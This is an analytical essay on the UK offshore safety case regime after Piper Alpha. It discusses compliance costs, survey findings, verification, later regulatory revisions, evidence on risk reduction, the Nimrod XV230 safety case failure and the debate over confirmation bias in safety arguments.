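HSE's evaluation concluded that the cost of the Regulations was at the lower end of its forecast of about £1.2 billion to £2 billion. HSE's economists had adapted this forecast from a revised assessment of September 1994, so that it covered the same years and used the same prices as the survey, although Baily later described it as the forecast in HSE's original cost-benefit assessment. By the end of 1994, the 19 companies had already spent about two-thirds of the £971 million. The match is therefore little evidence that HSE could have predicted the cost before it made the Regulations.

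The forecast was also easy to meet, because its upper figure was two-thirds higher than its lower one. Even so, the researchers' lower estimate of £1,189 million was just below HSE's minimum of £1,228 million. HSE reasoned that half of the missing management time should be counted as a cost of the safety cases, which would close the gap.

### The industry's £5 billion

In December 1995, UKOOA said that meeting new offshore regulations had cost £5 billion for 219 installations. That is about four times the researchers' estimate for the Safety Case Regulations and twice their estimate for all extra safety spending since Piper Alpha.

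Oil & Gas Journal gives no breakdown of the £5 billion. "New regulations" could include the 1989 rules on shutdown valves and the 1995 rules on fire and explosion, and the total could include improvements that companies had promised but not yet made. Bryan Taylor, UKOOA's technical director, had said in 1993 that the industry expected to spend £2 billion to £5 billion on improvements identified by safety cases, on top of £1 billion already spent. He said the total was uncertain because companies did not normally record safety spending separately.

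The types of installation give a rough check on the £5 billion figure. Of the 219 installations, 93 were mobile, and 83 of those were not producing oil or gas. The researchers estimated that drilling companies had spent only £50 million to £120 million on safety since Piper Alpha. If they were right, safety spending on the other 136 platforms and production vessels would have had to average about £36 million each for the total to reach £5 billion. Shell's average was about £20 million, even though it had some of the largest and most complicated platforms in the North Sea. Including earlier work that Shell left out, such as shutdown valves, would narrow the gap, but £5 billion still looks high unless it covers a good deal of ordinary spending or future work.

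Companies had reasons to quote a large figure, which showed the public that they had taken Piper Alpha seriously and supported their argument against further rules. In *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*, Woolfson accused the industry of trying to limit the cost of new regulation while claiming to have spent billions on safety. This criticism of the industry's motives does not show that the total was wrong. The survey is the better source for the cost of the Regulations because the researchers defined what they counted and published a breakdown.

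Earlier totals were just as hard to compare. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* quotes UKOOA's director general as saying that operators would have spent £750 million on safety measures by the end of 1990. A few months later, the energy minister Colin Moynihan told Parliament that the industry had spent or committed to spend about £900 million on shutdown valves and subsea isolation systems alone, but that the government had no comprehensive estimate (Hansard, 1991).

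### Benefits that few companies could measure

The companies in the survey reported less than £20 million in financial benefits from the Regulations between 1988 and 1995, under 2 per cent of what the researchers said the companies had spent on compliance. HSE had expected the benefits to be modest at first. It forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over the 15 years to 2006, against costs of about £1.55 billion to £2.4 billion.

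Only £1.1 billion of the forecast benefits came from a lower risk of catastrophe. The other £1.5 billion to £3.5 billion depended on better safety management reducing the number of smaller accidents. On HSE's figures, preventing another Piper Alpha would not have covered the cost of the Regulations by itself. However, the ALARP test does not require safety spending to pay for itself.

All the companies told the researchers that the benefits were considerably larger than the figure they had reported. They mentioned fewer accidents, less downtime, less lost production and better protected equipment. Many managers also expected risk assessment to help them spend safety money where it would do most good. However, only a minority thought changes in safety management had made operations more efficient, and several complained of extra paperwork. Managers also had some motive to believe the spending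 was worthwhile, because they had just approved hundreds of millions of pounds of it.

Some of the benefit could never appear in a company's accounts, because nobody can identify the accident that a new valve prevented. Martin Lovegrove, a London merchant banker, estimated that Piper Alpha would reduce its owners' cash flow by £2.02 billion before tax, in 1988 money, mostly through lost production. Avoiding one accident of that size would be worth more than the industry spent on complying with the Regulations by 1995. In Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Assess Cullen Report's Fallout* (1990), Lovegrove compares safety spending to an insurance premium and says managers find it much harder to approve £20 million for safety than for equipment with a 20 per cent yearly return.

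### Who paid

Taxpayers bore much of the cost of both the disaster and the safety work that followed. Oil companies paid high taxes on their profits, so lost income or extra expenses reduced their tax bills. Lovegrove calculated that Piper Alpha's owners would lose only £210 million in after-tax cash flow. He expected the industry to lose another £1.62 billion by the end of 1992 through temporary shutdowns, higher operating costs and new shutdown valves. The government would bear 64 per cent of that through tax relief, he estimated. If the same share applied to the average of £20 million that Shell spent on an installation, the work cost the company about £7 million, though the share may have changed by the time companies did most of the safety case work.

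The survey did not cover the regulator's own costs. Barrell reported that the government had promised to raise the budget for offshore safety from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. His division started with about 100 staff in April 1991 and aimed to grow to about 400 in three years. It also inspected installations and wrote new regulations, so only part of the budget was for assessing safety cases. In October 1999, HSE began to charge companies for assessments and inspections, according to Process Engineering's *HSE set to charge oil and offshore industry for safety work* (2000).

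Companies also had to keep paying after HSE accepted the first case. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) estimates that a production installation with a 25-year life would have needed about 16 submissions under the 1992 rules, including six routine updates due every three years. The 2005 rules abolished the routine updates and cut the total to about six submissions.

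A later revision could be much cheaper than a first case. When the rules changed again in 2015, operators had to add new information to each case and review the whole document. HSE's *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* puts the cost of this at about £30,000 for a production installation (range £15,000 to £45,000). Other new requirements cost extra, including about £45,000 for changes to independent verification. Operators kept the cost down by doing the work themselves instead of hiring consultants, and those with many installations could reuse some of the new material in other cases.

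## Who writes, owns and updates the case

BP wanted the people who ran each platform to own its safety case, but few people in the company had the skills to write one, and the deadlines were close. Wendes explains that BP gave each "asset", a single platform or a small group of linked ones, a good deal of freedom to run its own business. Having a central team write the case and hand it over would go against that way of working. It would also conflict with Cullen's view that a company should assess its installations mainly to assure itself that they were safe, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator.

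### BP's central team and the handover

BP set up the central team anyway. It worked out the company's response to Cullen's recommendations and wrote the methods for the four urgent studies. It also ran the fire and evacuation studies, which needed the scarcest skills. Each asset appointed a coordinator, who found engineers inside or outside BP for the other two studies. At its peak in 1991, the team had about 30 full-time members, and about ten people worked full-time on safety cases in the assets.

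Once BP realised how much work remained, including far more quantitative risk assessment (QRA) than it had planned, the assets strengthened their own teams and took over responsibility. When Wendes wrote his account in 1992, the central team had four full-time members and the assets had more than 20, with many part-time staff and consultants. The central team now gave advice and tried to keep the assets' methods consistent.

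Wendes thought the work had made people throughout BP more aware of major hazards. But he was writing halfway through the work, so he could not say whether platform staff came to treat the finished cases as their own. He also admitted that BP found it hard to keep to Cullen's priorities. The company had to predict what the regulator would demand, and its predictions influenced the studies.

### Why companies hired consultants for QRA

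Most companies paid outside contractors to do their QRA because they lacked the staff or expertise. According to HSE's 1995 evaluation, this was often the only part of the case they did not prepare themselves.

An outside analyst knew less than the company's own staff about how the company worked and what it would use the results for. The analyst was also hard to reach after delivering the report, when managers began to have questions. Some managers had trouble accepting results that conflicted with their own technical knowledge and experience, and without the analyst they had no easy way to find out whether the calculation or their own judgement was wrong.

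Many companies had begun to rely less on contractors by early 1995. The Aberdeen University researchers who ran HSE's surveys expected in-house specialists to do more of the work when the first three-yearly updates fell due. In-house analysts can answer questions for years, though they may share their colleagues' blind spots.

BP wanted its four consultancies to work in the same way but feared that strict instructions would demotivate them, so it developed the method with them. Wendes warned that risk figures "can look very imposing, comprehensive and authoritative", which makes it easy to overlook the assumptions behind them.

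### What 78 managers said

The researchers interviewed 78 managers at 25 companies between February and April 1995. The companies were the 16 producers and five rig owners from the cost survey, plus four contractors. At each producer and rig owner, the researchers tried to interview a board member, an operations manager, a safety manager and the manager in charge of an installation. About a third of the interviewees were safety managers, who had a professional interest in the new system.

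Most managers supported safety cases in principle, but they disagreed, sometimes within the same company, about how much difference the Regulations had made. Nine of the 21 producers and rig owners said the Regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 gave most of the credit to the Cullen report. The researchers acknowledged that settling this would require examining company documents and working practices as well as interviewing managers.

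Managers commonly complained that preparing and submitting a case was too bureaucratic, and supervisors offshore also had more procedures to document. Oil companies had recently passed contractors much of the responsibility for designing and running installations, and the contractors thought the Regulations took no account of this.

Drilling companies argued that the government had written the Regulations in response to a fire on a production platform, and that many of the hazards the Regulations addressed did not exist on a drilling rig. One of the five was hostile to the Regulations for this reason. Another complaint was that a company had to write a separate case for each installation, even when several had the same design.

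The drilling companies' complaint about repetition was reasonable, since most of the text for two identical rigs could be the same. Their claim that the work had no real benefit is weaker. Gas from a blowout can explode on a rig too, and HSE's questions led one rig owner to improve the controls and power supply for pumping out flooded compartments. Rigs built from the same drawings can also end up with different modifications, maintenance records and crews.

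### What 1,102 workers knew

To reach ordinary workers, the researchers handed out questionnaires to people travelling offshore. For two weeks in February and March 1995, they used ten of the 12 heliport terminals that regularly served the industry, and flights between Aberdeen and Shetland. They received 1,102 replies. HSE's report does not give the number of people who declined, so the sample may favour workers interested in safety.

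More than 90 per cent of the workers recognised a correct definition of a safety case. But almost one in four thought safety cases were instructions from HSE telling companies to make improvements, and more than one in five thought HSE was responsible for producing them. Many workers evidently knew roughly what a safety case was but did not know the main idea of the new system, that the company must make its own argument.

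Even so, 72 per cent said that requiring every installation to have an accepted case made them more confident that somebody was managing or reducing the risks. Most of the others felt no different, and only eight people felt less confident. This is good evidence that the system reassured workers, but little evidence about the risks themselves. The published results do not show whether people who thought HSE wrote the cases were more reassured than the rest.

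Among people who had worked on their installation for at least a year, 53 per cent had noticed changes in how managers ran it since the start of 1993. About 70 per cent of the changes they listed made them feel safer. Many of the changes that made them feel less safe were staff cuts and the heavier workloads that followed. The researchers did not blame the Regulations for the cuts, but thought the extra monitoring and documentation might have added to the workload.

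Companies were legally required to consult safety representatives, who speak for the workforce, when preparing a case. Yet 19 per cent of representatives did not know this, a higher share than among other workers. About a third felt poorly informed about the case for their own installation, and few regularly used their rights beyond reading it. These percentages are approximate because only 113 respondents had ever been representatives.

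### How an assumption gets lost

Technicians who maintain a valve need to know the safety case's assumptions about it, but they do not need to read the whole case. They are supposed to find those assumptions in a performance standard, which Brighton and colleagues say should cover what the equipment must do, how likely it must be to work when needed, and what conditions it must survive.

Suppose a consultant assumes that a shutdown valve closes 30 seconds after a leak begins. If gas leaks at 10 kilograms a second, 300 kilograms escape before the valve closes. The consultant uses this amount to calculate the size of the fire and the danger to the crew. The safety case gives the resulting risk, but the 30-second assumption appears only in an appendix to the consultant's report.

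Somebody else writes the maintenance schedule, which tells a technician to check once a year that the valve closes fully. As the valve ages, it begins to take 90 seconds to close. It still passes the test every year, but 900 kilograms would now escape. The consultant's arithmetic is still correct and the technician has followed the schedule, so neither has any reason to report a problem.

An assumption about reliability can disappear in the same way. If a valve has a hidden fault, nobody knows until the next test or the next emergency. On average, the fault will have been there for half the interval between tests. The fraction of the time that the valve is out of action is therefore roughly:

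failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

If the valve develops such a fault once in 25 years and the crew tests it every six months, it is out of action 1 per cent of the time. If a manager saves money by testing it every two years, the figure rises to 4 per cent, so the valve is four times as likely to fail in an emergency even though the safety case is unchanged.

Explosion calculations could depend on crews keeping vents clear and maintaining blast walls, so scaffolding left in front of a vent could make a calculation wrong. Brighton and colleagues found that companies sometimes buried such assumptions in supporting documents. This made HSE less confident that the companies had any system for keeping the assumptions true.

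To close the gap in the valve example, somebody has to find the 30-second figure in the appendix, make it a performance standard and put a timed test in the maintenance schedule. Somebody also has to tell the analysts when the valve fails the test, so they can work out whether the platform is still safe enough. Once its consultants have left, a company may have nobody who knows the figure exists.

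### When practice moves away from the case

Baily led an HSE team that developed assessment and inspection systems. In August 1996, nine months after the acceptance deadline, he wrote that working practices offshore could easily come to differ greatly from the accepted case. He thought companies were tempted to treat acceptance as the end of a project. Onshore teams had usually managed the writing, with extensive help from consultants who then left. The documents were also so technical that offshore workers struggled to connect them with their daily jobs.

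Inspectors had already used their legal powers to make a company keep a promise in its safety case to pass on essential information about controlling hazards. Baily does not say how many companies had broken such promises. HSE responded by drawing up a three-year inspection plan for each installation, based partly on what its assessors had learned from the safety case, and updating it over time.

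Many operators were looking for ways to make their cases easier to use. Baily suggested either a short, logical main document with technical appendices, or separate summaries for particular groups of workers. Workers had asked for much the same in the 1995 survey. A crane crew's summary could leave out the explosion modelling and explain which pipes a dropped load might break. It would not help with the slow valve, though, unless its author had first found the valve's closing time.

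### Independent verification

A 1996 rule change required companies to have an independent, competent person verify their safety-critical elements. These are the parts of an installation that could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident if they failed, or that exist to prevent or limit one. Verification replaced the certificates of fitness that HSE had found unconvincing in the first cases.

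Step Change in Safety's *Assurance and Verification practitioners' guide 2018* (2018) separates the company's own checks, called assurance, from those of the independent verifier. The company confirms that each element is suitable and stays suitable, and the verifier checks how it does so. In the valve example, the technician's timed test is assurance, and the verifier might watch the test or examine the records. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the company must still have a verification scheme to ensure that these elements are suitable and remain in good repair.

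Verification works best when the company has already turned the safety case's assumptions into measurable standards. An independent verifier can catch a slow valve only if they know how fast it should close. If the performance standard requires the valve to close but sets no time limit, the verifier may repeat the technician's mistake.

HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification* examined whether verification was better value than the old certificates. The researchers had too little cost data to compare the two numerically and could not separate the effects of verification from those of other changes, so they interviewed people in the industry instead. The interviews produced suggestions for improving verification but did not measure how much it had improved safety.

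### One case for an installation's lifetime

The 2005 Regulations replaced the three-yearly updates with one safety case that lasts from the start of operations until the company dismantles the installation. The company must get HSE's acceptance before making a major change and thoroughly review the case at least every five years. In the example in HSE's 2020 review, the 2005 Regulations also remove the design case and three cases for combined operations.

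In place of the design case, companies had to notify HSE about a new production installation before submitting their field development plan. HSE could then comment while the design was still easy to change, which it often could not do in the early 1990s. Companies also had to summarise in the case how they had consulted safety representatives. HSE gained the power to order a company to review or revise its case.

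HSE wanted its inspectors to spend less time reading and more time offshore, to prevent a culture of "paper safety" from displacing actual safety. This was sensible, because an inspector on a platform can ask to see a valve tested. The 2020 review concluded that the 2005 Regulations had achieved their objectives, but it gave no figure for the extra inspections and did not measure their effect. By then the 2015 Regulations had replaced the 2005 ones everywhere except in internal waters such as estuaries, where there were no installations.

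With fewer submissions, HSE also has fewer chances to notice that a case is out of date, so the five-yearly review matters more. According to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*, this review should give the company, the workforce and the regulator confidence that the case is still fundamentally sound. The company sends the regulator a summary of the review. HSE's *Thorough review inspection guide* sets out how inspectors should rate the way a company manages its reviews.

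### Past their sell-by date?

In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, Thompson and Taylor (2018), two consultants at ERM, asked whether safety cases still reduced risk or just kept "consultants and others busy in well-paid jobs". By then a case could run to 800 to 1,000 pages, more than twice the length of Shell's first ones. Thompson and Taylor thought such a case might satisfy the regulator and then sit unread.

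They blamed the growth partly on the rules. The number of regulations had risen from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015, and each case had to contain everything a reader needed to judge compliance. The regulator published 19 templates and guides for assessing different parts of a case. A specialist checking how an installation prevented excessive pressure might want a dozen kinds of information, including the calculated size of the opening in each relief valve. Companies also had to cover matters such as room temperature, windows and washbasins, which have little to do with major accidents.

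Thompson and Taylor wanted to keep safety cases but build them around the safety-critical elements. In the case, the company would explain how it had identified each element, what performance the element needed and why, and how it maintained and checked that performance. Most other details would stay in linked documents or databases. They also suggested a "light" version for the workforce, but opposed a standard template because companies might treat it as a box-ticking exercise.

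Thompson and Taylor's plan would move the valve's 30-second figure from the appendix to the main argument. Somebody would also have the new task of noticing when a change to a linked document undermined the case. They base the proposal on professional experience and do not report a trial of a shorter case.

HSE heard similar complaints when it reviewed the 2015 Regulations. Its researchers surveyed companies, safety representatives and inspectors in June and July 2019, then held workshops and interviews. They asked whether a safety case was the most effective way to manage major accident hazards offshore.

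| Group | Replies to the survey | Answered this question | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations | 27 | 21 | 20 |
| Safety representatives | 17 | 14 | 12 |
| HSE inspectors | 14 | 14 | 13 |

HSE concluded that the system was still fit for purpose. The survey is weak evidence for this because it was small and gathered opinions from people who worked with safety cases professionally or represented those affected. It also included far fewer offshore workers than the 1995 survey, so it cannot show whether ordinary workers had come to understand the cases better.

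The same groups were much less happy with the documents. A workshop participant said cases had grown to 1,000 pages, and a safety representative called them "almost impenetrable" for workers. One company said each new requirement made its case harder to produce, maintain and use. Only one company disagreed that safety cases were the most effective method. It said the whole safety management system controlled hazards, "not just one safety case that few people read".

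HSE gave this last answer little weight because nobody else had said the same. But others had made the complaint about readers, which is compatible with the favourable vote because a manager can believe that making a company argue for its safety is the best approach and still find the resulting document unusable. HSE found no opportunity to reduce the burden at that point, partly because the 2015 Regulations implemented a European directive. It planned to revisit the problems at the next review, five years later.

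### Checks that come too late

In *Lloyd's Register Next-Generation Verifiers*, Nawaz, Matellini and colleagues (2025) describe verification as still mainly reactive. They work for Lloyd's Register, which sells verification services, and for Liverpool John Moores University. Their paper appeared online in November 2025 but has a 2020 copyright date, so it is better evidence about the years before 2020 than about the present.

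Companies struggled to measure how often their safety-critical elements would be available when needed. Reports on this usually came out after a year, and sometimes late or not at all. Most relied on past records and did not analyse the current state of the plant. People were sometimes unsure whether the company's own checks or the verifier's visits were supposed to provide assurance, which could lead each side to rely on the other.

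Companies also assessed each element separately, although many safeguards work only in combination. Suppose that a gas detector, a fire pump and a deluge valve are each available 98 per cent of the time and fail independently. All three would be available together only about 94 per cent of the time, so the crew would lack the full system about one day in 17, even if a separate report on each element showed that it met a 98 per cent target.

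Nawaz and colleagues propose updating the estimates every quarter with a Bayesian network, a model that combines data and expert judgement about events that affect one another. It would use records of completed and overdue maintenance and repairs, and could include several connected safeguards. The paper also presents Lloyd's Register's own verification software, so the company has a commercial interest in the proposal. But the delay they describe is a real weakness. If a valve slows down in January, a yearly report may not show it until the following year, and the crew will depend on that valve until then.

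## Whether completed cases reduced risk

In its 1995 evaluation, HSE reported "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk" from the first offshore safety cases. The evidence came from 13 installations, where companies' figures implied that deaths would fall by about 70 per cent once the companies finished their planned improvements. HSE acknowledged that only the later record could properly test this prediction.

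### The sum behind the 70 per cent

HSE chose these installations because their safety cases contained enough data on individual risk before and after the planned work. It calculated the expected deaths per year by multiplying the individual risk by twice the number of people on board, to allow for regular crew members who were off duty on land.

Installation 2, a concrete platform that started up in 1970, had 183 people on board, so HSE counted twice that number, 366. The individual risk before the work was 2.5 in 1,000 a year, which gives 366 × 2.5/1,000, or 0.92 expected deaths a year. The company predicted that the work would cut this risk to 0.62 in 1,000, which would reduce expected deaths to 0.23 a year. The table shows the same calculation for the whole sample.

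| Installation | People on board | Individual risk per 1,000, before | Individual risk per 1,000, after | Expected deaths a year, before | Expected deaths a year, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 2 (1970) | 183 | 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| No. 9 (1978) | 155 | 3.9 | 0.83 | 1.21 | 0.26 |
| No. 13 (1978) | 214 | 2.2 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| The other ten | 575 | 0.25 to 5.2 | 0.1 to 5.2 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
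| All 13 | 1,127 | | | 3.96 | 1.12 |

HSE's published totals are 4 deaths a year before the work and 1.19 after it. HSE does not explain why these totals differ slightly from the sum of its own figures.

The doubling is also questionable, because HSE defines individual risk as the chance of death in a year of continuous exposure and only 183 people are on installation 2 at any one time. On that definition, there would be about 2 expected deaths a year across the 13 installations before the work, instead of 4. The percentage reduction is the same either way.

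According to HSE, the three old platforms in the table account for 82 per cent of the fall. Their share is so large because they started with large crews and high risks. Expected deaths on the other ten installations fell by 54 per cent. At one of these, a small platform that normally had no crew, the company predicted no change, although the platform's individual risk of 5.2 in 1,000 was the highest in the sample. Crews visited such platforms only for maintenance and repairs, so a real worker's yearly risk there would have been lower.

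The companies calculated all these figures themselves, with the usual uncertainty of offshore QRA. HSE argued that many errors would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but the effect of an unlisted hazard would not. If overlooked hazards caused one extra death a year across the 13 installations, both before and after the work, the true totals would be 5 and 2.19, a reduction of 56 per cent. The companies also had a reason to predict large improvements, because HSE was deciding whether to accept their cases.

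HSE attributed only part of the reduction in risk to the Regulations. The three old platforms were undergoing major modifications partly for commercial reasons, and some of the reduction came from reorganising the process plant. The sample covered only about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce and included no jack-up drilling rigs. HSE had not tested whether the sample represented the industry.

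Wilkinson, a former HSE regulator, gives clearer examples of cause and effect. While preparing the safety case for an oil platform from the 1970s, engineers realised that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves. The operator spent about £6 million on modifications. Another operator, anticipating the Regulations, put its living quarters on a separate structure, linked to the other platforms by a 70-metre bridge. It chose the length by predicting what would happen if a riser failed. Both changes moved people away from danger or made a large fire less likely, though nobody can say exactly how much they reduced the risk.

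HSE's economists had forecast that better hardware would cut the risk of a major disaster by 90 per cent within three years. HSE called the 70 per cent figure "broadly compatible" with a 90 per cent cut over a longer period, although a 70 per cent cut leaves three times as much risk.

### Checking whether the safeguards worked

The predictions could come true only if the companies kept their safeguards in working order. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 installations belonging to 33 companies in a campaign called Key Programme 3 (KP3). Powell (2008), then head of HSE's offshore division, explains in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* that HSE ran the campaign because low oil prices in the 1990s had led companies to cut staff and maintenance, and because two deaths in 2002 had resulted directly from equipment in poor condition.

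HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* reports that the inspectors worked in teams of three and rated each topic green, amber or red. They also looked at tests of individual safeguards, such as emergency shutdown valves and the dampers that close off ventilation ducts.

Offshore Technology reports that nearly 60 per cent of the installations fell below the desired standard for the physical state of the plant. SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) adds that inspectors found backlogs of 26,000 hours in non-routine maintenance. Powell, however, reports that companies had reasonable control over the main structures and the main pipes and vessels containing oil and gas, but that valves and other secondary equipment were in decline.

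Powell worried most about the refuge's ventilation and doors and about the deluge system, all of which had been key issues after Piper Alpha. Companies also did too few tests of complete safety systems, which made the systems less reliable. Many performance standards were still too vague to measure, so managers onshore could not tell whether the equipment met them.

KP3's inspectors did not recalculate the risk to crews, so nobody can use their findings to adjust the 70 per cent figure. Poor maintenance could still have had a large effect. If it had removed half of installation 2's predicted improvement, the installation would have had 0.57 expected deaths a year, two and a half times the figure in its safety case.

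KP3 is therefore strong evidence against assuming that the predicted reductions in risk lasted. It also reflects well on the regulator, because the KP3 visits checked whether particular safeguards did what they were supposed to do, unlike the superficial inspections of Piper Alpha. SHP reported that by July 2009 the industry had made good progress on the problems but needed to do more to maintain it.

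### Deaths and leaks

Eight people died in accidents on British offshore installations in the ten years to 2014/15, when the workforce was about 33,700, according to HSE figures reported by Oil and Gas Advancement. The total must leave out helicopter crashes, since one in April 2009 killed 16 people. If all these workers had faced the average risk that companies predicted for the 13 installations after improvements, about 18 would have died a year.

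The low number of deaths does not prove that the predictions were too high, because rare disasters can account for much of a predicted average. No accident on a British installation since 1988 has killed nearly as many people as Piper Alpha. Suppose the industry could originally expect such a disaster once in 20 years, and a 70 per cent cut in that risk made it once in 67 years. The chance of going 30 years without one would nearly triple, from 22 to 64 per cent. The absence of such a disaster is therefore moderate evidence that the risk fell, but it does not help to show how much of the fall was due to safety cases rather than better technology or maintenance.

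Leaks are more common than disasters, so they show sooner whether risk has fallen. In early 2018, an HSE specialist called Hynds told an industry meeting that work on asset integrity had helped reduce minor and significant leaks but not major ones, according to Offshore Engineer (2018). Investigators had blamed several recent major leaks on start-up procedures in which somebody had not fitted a valve correctly. Hynds compared this with Piper Alpha.

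Major leaks have since become rarer. The trade association OEUK says in *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025) that 2024 was the fifth year in a row without one. Preliminary counts in HSE's *Hydrocarbon Releases* (2026), which HSE had not validated, show none in 2025 either, and a fall in significant leaks from 27 in 2024 to 19 in 2025. According to minutes from HSE (2025), some sizeable gas releases in 2024 received a lower classification because of where they happened or because they were unlikely to escalate. The run without major leaks also began only in 2020, so it is hard to credit to safety cases from 1993.

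Companies still struggled to keep installations in the condition their safety cases assumed. Astutis, a training company, reports that nobody died offshore in 2024, but HSE rated 30 per cent of the topics it inspected as poor or worse. Maintenance was one of the weakest areas. OEUK says maintenance backlogs were falling, while the RMT union complained at HSE's May 2025 meeting that companies were not doing the overdue work. Both may be right, since the industry's total backlog can fall while particular platforms stay behind.

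### The Nimrod safety case

The strongest evidence against safety cases comes from the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The Ministry of Defence's safety case for the Nimrod had been completed 18 months earlier.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The designers had introduced the danger in three stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, connected more equipment to it in about 1979, and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave put the temperature of the pipes at 400 degrees and noted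 that this part of the aircraft had no automatic fire-extinguishing system.

The Nimrod safety case was retrospective, like the first offshore cases. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

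BAE Systems presented its part as complete in 2004, although it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them.

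The engineers had listed the hot duct as Hazard H73 but left it open and unclassified. The ministry's team later rated it "Tolerable". In November 2004, part of the same duct system had burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". Nobody had properly assessed the hazard that probably destroyed XV230, even though it was on the list.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a fire that happens on average once in 30 years has a 37 per cent chance of not happening in any 30-year period. Conditions had also changed, since the permanent refuelling equipment was newer than the aircraft and the air force had begun using its Nimrods more heavily in the late 1990s. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base could have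 explained how they used the aircraft, but they had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed.

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures and apologised unreservedly.

The case gave people a reason to stop worrying about a fire risk that already existed. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident. He therefore wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also proposed calling them "Risk Cases", to emphasise that their purpose was to manage risk.

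Haddon-Cave found similar problems in military safety cases generally. Many described an old aircraft as originally designed, without considering its age, and auditors checked how a case had been produced instead of whether it was right. In 2017 he pointed out that a former railway inspector had made a similar complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice.

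### Arguing for safety or looking for danger

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. An engineer who has to argue that the Nimrod's duct is safe can point to 30 years of flights. An engineer who has to explain how the duct could destroy the aircraft would look for places where fuel could reach it and ask whether the crew could put out a fire there.

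Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to safety cases in general. In a contribution to the online discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argues that confirmation bias leads engineers to write incorrect cases and affects reviewers too. She also argues that regulators would need an impractical amount of expertise to judge each argument separately. She thinks prescriptive rules based on past experience would work better unless somebody finds a way to counter the bias.

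The argument about reviewers is especially important because review is the obvious way to catch what a writer misses. Suppose a writer overlooks 20 serious flaws. A reviewer who starts afresh and finds 80 per cent of them leaves four. If the reviewer is instead persuaded by the writer's argument to look in the same places, and finds only 30 per cent, 14 remain.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, asked in the same discussion (2014) why the engineers who certify American civil aircraft did not also suffer badly from this bias. The challenge is fair, since someone must also judge whether a design complies with prescriptive rules. But a yes-or-no question about a specific rule leaves less room for persuasion than a long argument that a whole system is safe.

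In *Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply first written in 2011, Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a problem and says this is why British and Australian regulators challenge offshore cases so rigorously. He thinks Leveson relied too heavily on the Nimrod, whose safety case system he considers seriously flawed. He also questions her comparison with American nuclear submarines. One navy runs a few classes of similar submarines and can write detailed rules for them, while offshore installations differ widely in design and belong to many companies.

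HSE's record gives Wilkinson some support. Its assessors sent hundreds of serious issue notes about the first cases, which shows that they were willing to disagree with what they read. But the Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, who approved it without reading it. A second organisation is useful only if its staff have the time, knowledge and determination to find mistakes.

Another participant in the online discussion tried to list what the two sides agreed on. Nobody seemed to think a safety case could replace competent review. The remaining scientific disagreement was over whether writing the argument down makes confirmation bias worse. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, argues that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to write an unbiased case.

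Some supporters of safety cases want engineers to defend a different claim. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave endorsed a proposal by John McDermid and Tim Kelly, researchers at the University of York, that engineers should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should identify where more work is needed. For the Nimrod, this would have given the engineers a reason to put the open hazards at the front of the document. Kelly also warned that companies often have someone who can write a case but nobody who can challenge it.

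### How little anyone has measured

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, after companies had completed the first cases, so they cannot show that those cases reduced accidents either. He concedes that major accidents are too rare, and depend on too many factors, for a simple comparison to settle the question.

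Wilkinson's best evidence is a review that the consultancy Vectra wrote for HSE in 2003. It found "good support" for the view that the Regulations had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before they wrote their safety case. However, Vectra reviewed published opinions about the benefits of safety cases and did not measure accidents.

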